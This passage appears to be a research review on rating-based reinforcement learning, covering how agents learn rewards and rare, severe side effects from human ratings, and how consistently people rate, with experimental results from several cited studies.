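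In *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), the agent learns a reward from the ratings, as in RbRL. It also stores the rated segments and steers its policy away from those in every class except the highest, most strongly from those in the lowest. To measure how far the policy's behaviour is from each class, the method approximates both with normal distributions and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

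The weights on these pushes are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on from the lowest class upwards, so "very bad" counts twice as much as "bad". Wu and colleagues set these by hand and call the choice of values an open question. The method therefore still uses cardinal numbers, but in the policy instead of the reward.

In simulated tests on six tasks, each with three to six rating classes, the method's average return was higher than RbRL's in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and class count. The largest gain, 226% on Quadruped with five classes, is doubtful because the reported result (742.05 ± 50.99) is identical to the one for Walker with four classes. The printed update rule also has the wrong sign, and if implemented as written, it would move the policy towards the bad segments.

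Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, kept the cross-entropy loss and added a second one. It gives each rated segment a target return,

target = ln(1 + α × (sum of the rating over all steps)),

with α = 0.5, and penalises the squared difference between this target and the predicted return. The learner adjusts the weights on the two losses during training, so that the one it fits more closely counts for more.

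Their stated reason is that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes, so it wouldn't matter whether a clip rated 3 looked more like a 4 or a 1. That is true of an ordinary classifier, but RbRL calculates all its probabilities from a single return, so the order does affect its loss. With five equally wide classes and k = 30, a clip whose return is in the middle of class 3 has a loss of 1.7 if the rater chose 4 and 5.3 if the rater chose 1.

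The new target sets a fixed distance between classes, which RbRL does not, but that distance comes from the logarithm. For a clip of 50 steps, the targets for classes 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 3.26 and 3.93. If these classes stood for "severe", "mild" and "none", a severe effect would be 5.8 times as bad as a mild one. For a clip of ten steps, the ratio would be 4.0. A designer could change how much worse "severe" is than "mild" just by showing longer clips.

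With 2,000 simulated ratings per task, the combined loss consistently did better than RbRL on the same six tasks. It also did better than an agent trained on the true reward when the number of classes was suitable. A learned reward can evidently be easier to learn from than the original. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show whether the learned reward's distances match anyone's judgement.

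A third variant changes the rater. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, had Google's Gemini, a model that handles both images and text, grade the agent's behaviour against a written description of the task. Such models sometimes give badly wrong labels, and cross-entropy is sensitive to these because it has no upper limit. Luu and colleagues replaced it with the absolute error

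Σᵢ |μ(i) − Q(i)| = 2(1 − Q(label)),

which can't exceed 2. In the earlier example, labelling the clip "none" instead of "severe" raises the cross-entropy loss from 2.2 to 6.4, but the absolute error only from 1.8 to 2.0. A wildly wrong label therefore has little more influence than a slightly wrong one. Luu and colleagues also changed how they sample and weight the ratings, to cope with classes of very different sizes. They report better results than earlier methods that obtained rewards from vision-language models, on both navigation and robot control.

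### Learned thresholds in 2026

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) went back to ordinal regression in *MAVRL*, using the ordered logistic model from the previous section with a trajectory's return in place of the harm of a single effect. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, and the learner can estimate them along with the reward instead of matching class counts. *MAVRL* also learns from comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for the probability of the observed response under a given reward, and the learner looks for a reward that accounts for all the feedback.

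All the feedback was simulated. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 a nearly optimal one, agents trained on ratings alone scored between 41 and 60 in three grid worlds, 57 in a lunar landing task, and 99 and 100 in two simple balancing and swinging tasks. Maps of the learned rewards suggest that the grids were harder because ratings reliably identified the goal but gave little information about the squares around it, where side effects would happen. With all four kinds of feedback, the scores were between 94 and 100, partly because the learner had more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total constant, a single informative kind often did better than a mixture in the grid worlds.

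They also measured how far the learned rewards in the grids were from the true ones, on a scale where 0 means the two differ at most in things such as unit and zero point. Ratings alone gave distances between 0.47 and 0.62. Combining all the feedback still gave distances between 0.38 and 0.52, although the policies scored at least 95. An agent can evidently do very well on a benchmark with an inaccurate reward, so high scores are weak evidence that a method has learned how far apart the classes should be.

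A method can learn its thresholds and still treat the levels as equally spaced at a later step. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model for chatbots on four levels of user feedback, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. It uses ordinal regression to avoid assuming equal intervals between the levels. But it then numbers the levels 1 to 4 and uses the expected value of the predicted level as the final reward, which treats the intervals as equal.

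Learning the thresholds also creates a problem, which *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) analyses for graded comparisons, where people say how much better one answer is than another. If the model classifies most examples correctly, training can reduce the loss by scaling up all the rewards and thresholds together, so it needs an extra term to limit their scale. The same unbounded growth occurs in ordinal regression when raters never disagree.

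Ratings also don't distinguish between clips in the same class, whatever the thresholds. White and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024 and suggested starting with ratings, to learn quickly which behaviour is good or bad overall, then refining the reward with comparisons. *RoboDemo* (2026), a system for robots that handle objects in long tasks, trains its reward on both at once. It learns four thresholds from grades on a five-point scale, and the same reward must also predict which of two examples a judge preferred.

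## Can ratings teach an agent about rare, severe side effects?

Ratings can probably teach an agent about a rare, severe side effect if the learner gets several clear examples of it, but this remains largely untested. White and colleagues evaluated RbRL, and Kharyal and colleagues evaluated R4, on simulated movement and balancing tasks, where a low rating means that the agent is doing its task badly. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) is about how to choose RbRL's settings. Luu and colleagues used tasks closer to those of a household robot, such as opening a drawer or putting an object away, but they measured only the success rate, so a robot that knocked a cup to the floor while opening the drawer would have scored as well as one that left the cup alone.

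No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have tested RbRL, R4 or their variants on negative side effects. The nearest evidence comes from safety research on robots and chatbots. That research is relevant because a single overall rating doesn't show which step caused the harm or whether the rater objected to harm at all, and because severe cases are scarce.

### Finding the harmful step

*Credit assignment* means working out which steps led to a rating. Suppose one breakage lowers the return of a 50-step clip by 10. A reward model can fit the rating by subtracting 10 when the vase breaks, or by subtracting 0.2 at every step. With the second reward, the agent would avoid the whole route but give little weight to the breakage itself. R4 is slightly biased towards spreading the penalty this way because it penalises squared rewards, and 50 × 0.2² is 2, while 10² is 100. Similar clips without the breakage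 correct the mistake.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, keep the task reward and learn a separate cost for each step. An evaluator watches a trajectory and marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. But this product is hard to train on when segments are long, because 500 steps that are each 99% safe give only 0.7%. The researchers therefore give each step the label of its segment and train a classifier on the steps. Its best estimate of the probability that a step is safe is

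(appearances in safe segments) / (all appearances),

and the algorithm treats the step as unsafe if this is below 1/2.

If the evaluator makes no mistakes, a step that breaks a vase never appears in a safe segment, so its estimate is 0. A harmless step beside the vase might appear in five safe segments and eight unsafe ones, giving it an estimate of 5/13, and the algorithm wrongly treats it as unsafe. All such errors overstate the cost, so a policy that stays within the cost limit under the learned costs also does so under the true costs, provided that the feedback covers every state. However, the agent may be too cautious. Mistaken labels also break the guarantee. If the evaluator overlooks a kind of breakage as often as they notice it, the estimate for that breakage is 1/2 and the algorithm treats it as safe.

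Chirra and colleagues tested the method in 11 simulated benchmark environments, with a program as the evaluator. In seven of them, it came within about 80% of the best run that used the true costs. One label per episode was enough in the environments that limited the agent's position or speed. In those with small obstacles, the evaluator had to label every step, because the agent touches the obstacles only briefly. Breaking a vase is more like hitting a small obstacle than speeding, so one rating for a long clip may not be enough to show when the vase broke.

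*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025; ICML 2026) needs neither the costs nor the cost limit. After each step, its network predicts the probability that a rater would still accept the trajectory. If this probability falls from 0.98 to 0.05 at the seventh step, that step gets a factor of 0.05/0.98, or about 0.05, while steps that barely change the probability get factors near 1. The product of the factors is the prediction for the whole trajectory, so the network can learn from a single accept or reject label for each trajectory.

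The rater can also label only the beginning of a trajectory. If the first 20 steps are acceptable and the first 40 are not, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40. A rater could locate one breakage in a 64-step clip with six further labels by repeatedly halving the interval. This relies on Low and colleagues' assumption that later actions can't undo a violation, which is true of a broken vase but not of a puddle that the robot mops up.

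The method learned policies that satisfied the hidden constraints across 12 simulated tasks, using labels the researchers derived from the simulators' true costs. The researchers usually required 90% of trajectories to be acceptable. For severe harm, a designer would want a much stricter requirement, which is also harder to check. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 causes severe harm takes about 3,000 runs with no such harm.

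Both methods use yes-or-no labels. A designer could extend them to severity ratings by learning one cost function for any harm and another for severe harm, but neither paper tests this.

### Separating harm from task success

An overall rating also hides the reason for a low grade. A rater might call one clip "neutral" because the robot crossed the room quickly but broke a vase, and another "neutral" because the robot broke nothing but got stuck in a corner. The learner gets the same label for both. The rater has also decided how much damage to accept for a fast crossing, and the designer can't recover that decision from the label or change it later. Overall ratings make severe side effects even harder to find, because the lowest class fills up with clips in which the agent only failed at its task.

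One remedy is to ask raters for two ratings of each clip, one for the task and one for harm. This doubles the number of judgements, but raters still watch each clip only once. The learner can then build a task reward and a separate penalty for harm, as the task-first planners require.

Chatbot research offers some evidence that judging harmlessness separately from helpfulness improves training. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had annotators compare chatbot answers in two ways, either judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately or making a single judgement that balanced the two. The researchers fine-tuned three language models on each kind of data and measured their win rates against the original models. With separate judgements, the win rate for helpfulness was 3 to 6 percentage points higher than with single judgements. For harmlessness, it was 5 to 6 points higher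 for two models but only 0.4 points higher for the third. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the training algorithm also differed. Only the separate judgements allowed the researchers to train a cost model.

Learning about harm may also take more data than learning about the task. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a similar project on models that handle images and text, trained one model to predict which of two answers was more helpful and another to predict which was safer. With 5,000 comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 82.2% of the time and the safety model 54.5%, barely better than guessing. With 30,000, they were right 86.3% and 80.4% of the time. The dataset contained many harmful examples, so the gap could be wider where harm is rare.

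The same researchers also compared two ways of combining the learned models. When they fixed the weight on harm in advance, the results depended heavily on the weight, and extreme values produced gibberish. When the algorithm raised the weight while harm exceeded a limit and lowered it afterwards, the win rates for helpfulness and safety were both around 70%, whatever the starting weight. The algorithm can adjust the weight this way because helpfulness and harm are rated separately.

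Both projects also labelled harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe, but the researchers used these labels to train filters. The cost models learned only from comparisons and a yes-or-no harm label. The PKU-SafeRLHF filter's results suggest that a learner can detect harm well but grade its severity poorly. The filter caught 94% of unsafe exchanges, but it recognised only 64% of the severe ones as severe, compared with 85% for moderate and 47% for minor.

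### One severe clip among a hundred

Suppose a rater has labelled 100 clips for harm alone, 90 as "none", 9 as "mild" and 1 as "severe". Raising Q, the predicted probability of the rater's label, from 1% to 99% for the severe clip lowers RbRL's loss by ln 99, or about 4.6. Raising Q from 90% to 95% for the 90 harmless clips lowers it by 90 × ln(0.95/0.90), or about 4.9. A slight improvement on clips the model already gets right therefore lowers the loss more than recognising the only severe accident does.

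The severe clip still has some influence on training. Suppose the model can tell breakages from harmless clips but not severe breakages from mild ones. The ten breakages, one of them severe, have rescaled returns from 0 to 0.18 in steps of 0.02, and the harmless clips lie between 0.8 and 1. RbRL sets the class boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as received that rating, which puts the boundary between "severe" and "mild" at 0.01 and the next one at 0.49. If the severe clip is at 0.10 and the consistency setting k is 30, the model gives "severe" a probability of 21%. The clip's loss is then 1.6, a third of the total for all 100 clips. Swapping it with the mild clip at 0 would reduce the total from 4.6 to 3.2, so training on all the clips together favours the correct order.

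But learners usually train on small random batches. The version of RbRL that Luu and colleagues describe rescales the returns and sets the boundaries within each batch. With batches of 20, four out of five batches lack the severe clip, and about one in ten contains only harmless clips. The lowest return in an all-harmless batch still becomes 0, where the formula gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, even though the rater called every clip harmless. In Luu and colleagues' experiments with unbalanced ratings, the reward model tended to predict the most common rating for everything.

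R4 avoids this problem by drawing one clip from every class. With 64 draws per update, the average number of appearances is:

| Training method | Each harmless clip | Each mild clip | The severe clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random batch of 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R4 with 64 draws | 0.7 | 7.1 | 64 |

Drawing the severe clip 64 times gives it plenty of influence but adds no new information. If the clip shows a vase breaking on a hard floor beside a window, the reward model can rank it last by penalising hard floors, windows or broken vases. A second severe clip without a window would help distinguish between these explanations. If the first clip's label is wrong, every draw repeats the same error, so the extra draws can't average it out.

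Some of R4's other features suit ratings of task success better than ratings of harm. In simulation, Kharyal and colleagues merged the classes for poor behaviour as the agent improved, which would erase the difference between mild and severe harm. Their method for selecting clips also favours trajectories and segments with high predicted returns, so once the model predicts low returns for breakages, the rater will see fewer of them.

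### What balanced batches and a flatter loss can do

Luu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the absolute error, put clips from every class into every batch, and weighted the classes according to their size. Their method beat all the alternatives on six of seven simulated tasks or groups of tasks, with three runs each. When they removed one change at a time, the new loss mattered most, while balancing was particularly useful for opening a drawer and sweeping a puck into a hole.

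Most of their clips were bad early in training, and good ones became more common as the agent improved. The example has the opposite imbalance, because clips of severe side effects are scarce from the start and become scarcer as the agent learns to avoid them.

The absolute error could also be harmful here, because it is meant to reduce the influence of badly wrong labels, and the label for the first severe accident may look just like one. When the model gives the correct label a probability of 1%, the absolute error changes that label's score about 50 times less than cross-entropy does. A large weight on the severe class can compensate, but it would equally amplify the effect of a harmless clip that the rater called severe by mistake. It seems safer to have a person check the few severe labels and then use a loss that doesn't reduce their influence.

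A vision-language model also needs a description of what counts as harm. If its task description is only "open the drawer", it has no instruction to lower the grade for a broken cup. A designer could ask it a second question about damage, but this would work best for harms someone had anticipated.

### Harm that depends on the whole trajectory

Some side effects are *non-Markovian*, meaning that the harm depends on earlier steps as well as the current state and action. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a car that splashes through puddles, which its owner might tolerate occasionally but not all the way to work. They label each whole trajectory "none", "mild" or "severe", according to the worst effect in it. The method in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns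 of Undesirable Trajectories* also learns from category labels on trajectories, because numerical penalties are harder for designers to specify.

A *finite state controller* predicts the label, using a small number of nodes as a simple memory. At each step, it receives a few facts, such as whether the car is driving fast through a puddle and whether a pedestrian is nearby, and moves to another node with a learned probability. At the end of the trajectory, the last node and the last observation determine the probability of each label. The training data don't show which nodes the controller should visit, so the learner alternates between estimating the visits and improving the probabilities.

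In a box-pushing task, dirtying up to 25% of a rug counted as mild and dirtying more counted as severe. After training on 75 trajectories, an eight-node controller predicted 91% of the labels correctly on 305 others. Its F1 score for severe effects, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83. With only four nodes, the score was 0.45. The driving task needed 300 training trajectories, and a seven-node controller scored 0.87 for severe effects.

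The planner then tracks the controller's node along with the ordinary state. It maximises the task return subject to a separate limit on how often each label may occur, so a designer can allow some mild effects and no severe ones without deciding how many mild effects equal a severe one. In the driving task, the resulting policy caused no mild or severe effects in 10,000 simulated runs. In the box-pushing task, the planner found no solution when it could sacrifice up to 15% of the task value, but avoided all side effects when the limit was 20%.

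These results show that an agent can learn to predict and avoid severe side effects from a few labelled trajectories, but the effects weren't rare. Before the agents learned about side effects, their policies caused severe ones in 95% of the box-pushing runs and in every driving run. The researchers collected the training data with a version of those policies that sometimes acted at random, so severe examples were probably common. They also chose which facts the controller observed, and left noisy training data to future work.

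In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects*, a thesis on the same method, Srivastava (2023) acknowledges that most research in this area deals with frequent side effects because data on them are easier to collect. The thesis covers only side effects that are frequent, avoidable and not safety-critical.

### Getting severe examples without causing harm

An agent that learns from its own behaviour usually has to cause an accident before anyone can rate it. If 1% of clips contain a severe effect, collecting ten examples takes about 1,000 clips and ten accidents, which may be acceptable if the agent is breaking cheap vases but not if it is hitting pedestrians.

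Accidents in a simulator do no harm, and what an agent learns from them can carry over to a different machine. Chirra and colleagues learned costs from a simple simulated robot and used them, without further feedback, to train a four-legged one. In a task with obstacles, the second robot's average cost was 37, compared with 41 for the same robot trained on the true costs, though it earned less return. The learned costs transferred because they depended only on the robot's surroundings, such as the distance to an obstacle, and not on its own movements. Both robots were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show that the costs would transfer to a real house.

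A more basic limitation of simulators is that designers who left an effect out of the agent's model or reward may leave it out of the simulator too. If they never thought about wet paint, for example, no simulated wall will have it. Simulators are therefore better at producing more examples of known harms than at revealing unknown ones.

Records of past accidents can reveal harms that nobody expected. Srivastava lists past deployment as one source of training data, along with exploration and human feedback. But an incident report often describes only the outcome, while the learner needs the states and actions that led to it. It also needs records of ordinary trips through the same places, or it may wrongly treat the hallway where the accident happened as the cause. Companies could keep full logs of routine operation so that each accident can be compared with many harmless trips.

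Researchers can also create severe examples on purpose. For the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, Ji and colleagues gave a language model their rules for the severity levels and had it write prompts ranging from minor to severe harm. Robot designers could similarly stage accidents with plastic vases, edit videos or write descriptions, and ask raters to grade each outcome as if it were real. The ratings would show how bad each outcome is but not how often it happens, which designers could estimate from records of normal operation.

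When raters have little time, they should rate unusual behaviour first. Chirra and colleagues ask for feedback only on trajectories that contain enough states the evaluator hasn't seen before. This method worked better with about 1,950 queries than selecting trajectories at random or by the model's uncertainty did with a budget of 2,000. It would help a rater find a rare accident in an unfamiliar place, but could miss one in a place the robot visits every day.

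Raters can sometimes judge an action before the robot carries it out. In an approval query, a person who foresees that the action would break a vase can label it "severe" while the vase is still intact.

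## How consistently do people use a rating scale?

People can often repeat a rating to within two points on an 11-point scale, but they seldom give the exact same score twice. Their ratings match other people's less closely than their own earlier ones, and their standards shift with what they have recently seen. Most of the evidence comes from ratings of robot movements, translations, chatbot answers and images, so it applies only indirectly to ratings of side effects such as broken vases.

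### Four sources of inconsistency

Suppose a robot chips a vase and the owner calls the damage "mild". The same damage could get a different label for any of four reasons.

- *Random error.* The same person, with the same standards, gives a different answer on a second viewing. This happens most when the damage is close to a threshold between labels.
- *Different thresholds.* One owner calls any chip "severe", while another keeps that label for vases beyond repair. Both may be perfectly consistent.
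- *Drift.* A rater's thresholds move during a session, perhaps because they get tired or learn what the robot can do.
- *Context effects.* The answer depends on what else the rater has seen. A chip may look trivial after three smashed vases.

Collecting more ratings reduces random error, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. It doesn't correct for an owner who is consistently strict. Drift in a rater's standards is hard to distinguish from changes in a learning agent's behaviour. If the ratings improve, the agent may have become more careful or the rater more tolerant.

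### Measuring agreement on ordered labels

The simplest measure of consistency is the percentage of matching labels, but some matches happen by chance. *Krippendorff's alpha*, named after the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Observed disagreement is the average squared distance between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average squared distance between any two ratings in the whole set. Perfect agreement gives an α of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The formula works for several raters or for one person's repeated answers.

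The distance between "none" and "severe" should be larger than the distance between "mild" and "severe". If the penalties are 0 for none, m for mild and s for severe, confusing "none" with "severe" changes the penalty by s, while confusing "mild" with "severe" changes it by s − m. The first change is larger on every scale that keeps the ratings in order (0 < m < s).

The ordinal version of α captures this without assigning numbers to the labels. It measures the distance between two labels by counting the ratings between them, plus half of the ratings at each label. With 8 ratings of "none", 7 of "mild" and 5 of "severe", the distance from "mild" to "severe" is 3.5 + 2.5 = 6, and the distance from "none" to "severe" is 4 + 7 + 2.5 = 13.5. An interval version uses the numbers 0, 1 and 2 instead, which assumes equal steps between labels.

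Suppose two people grade ten clips and agree on nine: four "none", three "mild" and two "severe". The table shows how α depends on how they disagree about the tenth.

| The tenth clip | Unordered labels | Ordinal distances | Interval distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| One says "mild", the other "severe" | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| One says "none", the other "severe" | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

When severe effects are rare, α can be very different from the percentage of matches. Suppose two people grade 100 clips. Both rate 98 clips "none". Each person rates one of the other two "severe", and the other person rates that clip "none". They agree on 98% of the clips, but α is slightly below zero because they never agree on which clip is severe. A designer who cares about severe harm should look at α, or at agreement on the severe clips alone.

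### Rating the same thing twice

*From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on robots. The researchers showed 90 online workers 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then showed them the same clips again without telling them. Half of the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The last column of the table below shows how often answers would match by chance if every answer were equally likely.

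| Scale | What counts as a match | Average self-agreement | Random clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10 | within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the longer scale is about as consistent as the binary one if small mismatches are allowed. That is fair, but a tolerance of 2 treats up to five neighbouring scores as the same answer. A learner that distinguishes a 6 from a 7 is mostly fitting noise, at least for a single rating.

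People may compare two items more consistently than they score one, but the evidence is weak. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked 16 people to rate translations on a five-point scale and 14 others to choose the better of two translations. Some items appeared twice. The average agreement between a person's repeated answers, measured by α, was 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and individuals varied a lot in both groups. The researchers had selected pairs of translations that differed strongly in estimated quality, which probably made the comparisons easier.

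Large reversals also occur when people rate harm. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. Across 281 pairs of ratings for these requests, the two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases, but by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language. Because the wording changed, these differences could be context effects as well as random error.

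In the same paper, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This is one of 44 exact repeats that the researchers selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it shows that such swings happen but not how often. Raters also have very little to judge in a greeting, unlike in a side effect as definite as a broken vase.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of raters scored harm about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The researchers infer that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But a rater who gives nearly everything 100 will appear consistent, so the same pattern could arise even if both halves rated with equal care.

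### One scale, different thresholds

People agree with one another less than with themselves. In Kreutzer and colleagues' study, agreement between raters (α) was only 0.23 for five-point ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Putting each person's ratings on a common scale raised α for the ratings to 0.28, which suggests that some people preferred higher or lower scores. Most of the disagreement remained, so the raters also ranked the translations differently.

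Raters said it was hard to weigh different types of error against each other, and to score a long sentence with very few but serious mistakes. A clip in which a robot does 49 things well and breaks an heirloom poses the same problem.

Yu and colleagues tested whether each person's distribution of ratings differed from each other person's. On the 0-to-10 scale, the average rater differed significantly from 84% of the others, compared with 58% when the only choices were "good" and "bad". The longer scale leaves more room for personal habits, but a statistical test also detects differences more easily with eleven possible answers than with two.

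Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, examined how well harm scores from 0 to 4 tracked severity. Ordinary raters from different demographic groups had scored AI-generated images, and experts following written guidelines had judged the same images safe or unsafe. The researchers took the most common score in each group and calculated two measures:

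- *Weighted recall area* is the probability that an image judged unsafe has a strictly higher score than one judged safe. Random scores would give 0.4.
- *Monotonic precision area* measures how steadily the share of unsafe verdicts rises from each score to the next. Random scores would give about 0, and the maximum is 1.

The table shows the range across five ethnic groups.

| Type of harm | Weighted recall area | Monotonic precision area |
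|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.62–0.66 | 0.34–0.45 |
| Violence | 0.50–0.55 | 0.25–0.31 |
| Bias | 0.48–0.54 | 0.18–0.21 |

Raters tracked the experts best on sexual content and worst on bias, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to bias being harder to judge objectively. The ranking of rater groups also varied by type of harm. Latinx raters had the lowest monotonic precision area for sexual content but the second highest for violence, so a group that tracks the experts poorly on one type of harm may track them well on another.

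A low score on these measures shows a mismatch with the reference, not careless rating. Groups of Black raters had the lowest scores when the reference was the rest of the crowd, but not when it was the experts. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgement may not reflect severity as historically marginalised groups perceive it. A robot designer faces a similar choice of reference, since the majority may judge a scratched table differently from its owner.

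### The human study of R4

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on ratings from eight people. R4 learns rewards by comparing predicted ranks with ratings. Seven people rated clips of Reacher, a robot arm that should move to a target and stay there, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. Seven of the eight worked in computing or AI, so they were not typical robot owners.

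Participants read a description of good and bad behaviour and practised before rating any clips. They could replay or skip clips. They chose their own number of classes and could extend the scale later, for example by giving −1 to a clip worse than any they had rated 0. They rated 159 clips for Reacher and 115 for Hopper, and the researchers randomly selected 100 of each person's ratings per task for training.

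The participants used 4 to 12 classes, with an average of 6 to 7. They used some classes much more than others, and some people put only one clip in a class. A wrong label on such a clip strongly affects R4 because R4 uses that clip in every draw.

People also often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the task's built-in reward. Some of this variation may be random error, but some probably reflects real preferences. The instructions for Reacher, for instance, told participants to prefer slow, controlled movements, and two clips with the same return can differ in how controlled they look. The paper reports no repeated ratings of the same clip, so we can't tell how much of the variation was error.

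Despite these differences, agents trained with R4 did better than agents trained with the original rating-based method, RbRL, on the same ratings:

| Task | Final return, R4 | Final return, RbRL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

R4 also learned significantly faster on both tasks, and it performed only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. These results show that R4 can use inconsistent ratings, but not that the ratings were consistent. The agents only had to learn which movements were better overall, and that is easier than learning how much worse one kind of damage is than another.

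Participants reported a low workload, with an average score of 2.05 from 1 (low) to 7 (high) on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Mental demand and effort both averaged 2.29, and participants' ratings of their own success averaged 4.86. The researchers added the questionnaire after the first three people had finished, so at most five people answered it.

The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that rating is easier than comparing. Kharyal and colleagues cite White and colleagues' finding that people felt less mental effort when giving ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues found a slight difference in the other direction. Their participants scored five-point rating at 4.8 and comparison at 5.7 on a scale where 10 means "very easy".

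### Standards that move during a session

Yu and colleagues' repeated clips also provide evidence of drift. Between the first and second viewing, 41 of the 45 people using the 0-to-10 scale changed their average rating by more than half a point, with 25 becoming more generous and 16 becoming stricter. A designer therefore can't correct for drift by assuming that everyone becomes more generous.

Drift was less clear on the binary scale ("good" or "bad"). The average shifted by more than 0.05 for 33 of 45 people, but some of those shifts were probably due to chance. A typical person changed about 24 of their 100 answers. If each of those answers were equally likely to change in either direction, the average would shift by that much about 30% of the time. By a stricter statistical test, the shift was significant for 15 people on the binary scale and 27 on the longer one.

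Comparisons may also drift. In tests of *FARPLS* (2024), a tool that helps people compare robot trajectories, participants became faster during the session. The researchers attribute this to participants' growing familiarity with the task and their own criteria. If people are still working out their criteria during the first few clips, a practice round excluded from the training data would be worthwhile.

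### Ratings alone and side by side

People may apply different standards when they judge items separately and when they compare them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had one group of people rate chatbot answers from 1 to 7 and another group compare pairs of the same answers. They then inferred a winner from each pair of ratings and checked it against the direct comparison. The two methods gave different verdicts on 59.4% of 500 pairs, but most of those differences involved ties:

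| Ratings and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict, including ties | 40.6% |
| Ratings tied, comparison picked a winner | 27.5% |
| Ratings picked a winner, comparison tied | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ratings often tie because the scale is too coarse to show small differences. Two answers can both deserve a 6 even though one is slightly better, just as two broken vases can both be "mild". When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

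Even so, the agreement was low. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same proportions of wins and ties would still have matched on about 33% of pairs. A different group of 13 people did each task, so some of the disagreement came from differences between people rather than from the format.

Bansal and colleagues also had people rate two answers shown together, using the same 1-to-7 scale. On 58% of pairs, the winner inferred from these ratings differed from the one inferred from separate ratings. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. Showing vase clips in pairs to save time may therefore produce different severity ratings than showing them one at a time.

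### Ratings that depend on earlier behaviour

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that people can reward an action after bad behaviour and punish the same action after better behaviour. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider that ran from −50, labelled with punishments such as a mild electric shock, to 50, labelled with praise and treats.

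The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, one group saw it cross the green squares, another saw it take a long but safe route, and a third saw it take the shortest safe route. In the final round, every group saw it take the long safe route, and its first step was identical for everyone. The table shows the feedback on that step.

| Earlier behaviour | Average feedback | Median feedback |
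|---|---|---|
| Bad (crossed the green squares) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Adequate (long safe route) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (shortest safe route) | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback after bad behaviour differed significantly from feedback in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. People apparently rewarded the dog that had improved and punished the dog that kept taking the long way round.

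This is a problem for a learner that treats each rating as an absolute measure of the action. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the problem using TAMER, an earlier method that treats feedback as examples of the correct reward. They taught a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one more small reward for staying, it moved forward.

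The reward had the opposite of its intended effect because it was smaller than the learner's existing estimate. Suppose the estimate was 10 for staying and 6 for moving. If the trainer gives a reward of 1 to mean that staying is still correct, the reward lowers the estimate for staying. Once that falls below 6, moving has the higher estimate.

Severity ratings could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a robot that used to smash vases on hard floors breaks one on carpet, and its relieved owner rates the severity "none". After months without an accident, the robot scratches a table, and the owner rates that "mild". A learner that takes both labels literally will conclude that scratching a table is worse than breaking a vase, and more ratings of the same kind would not correct the order.

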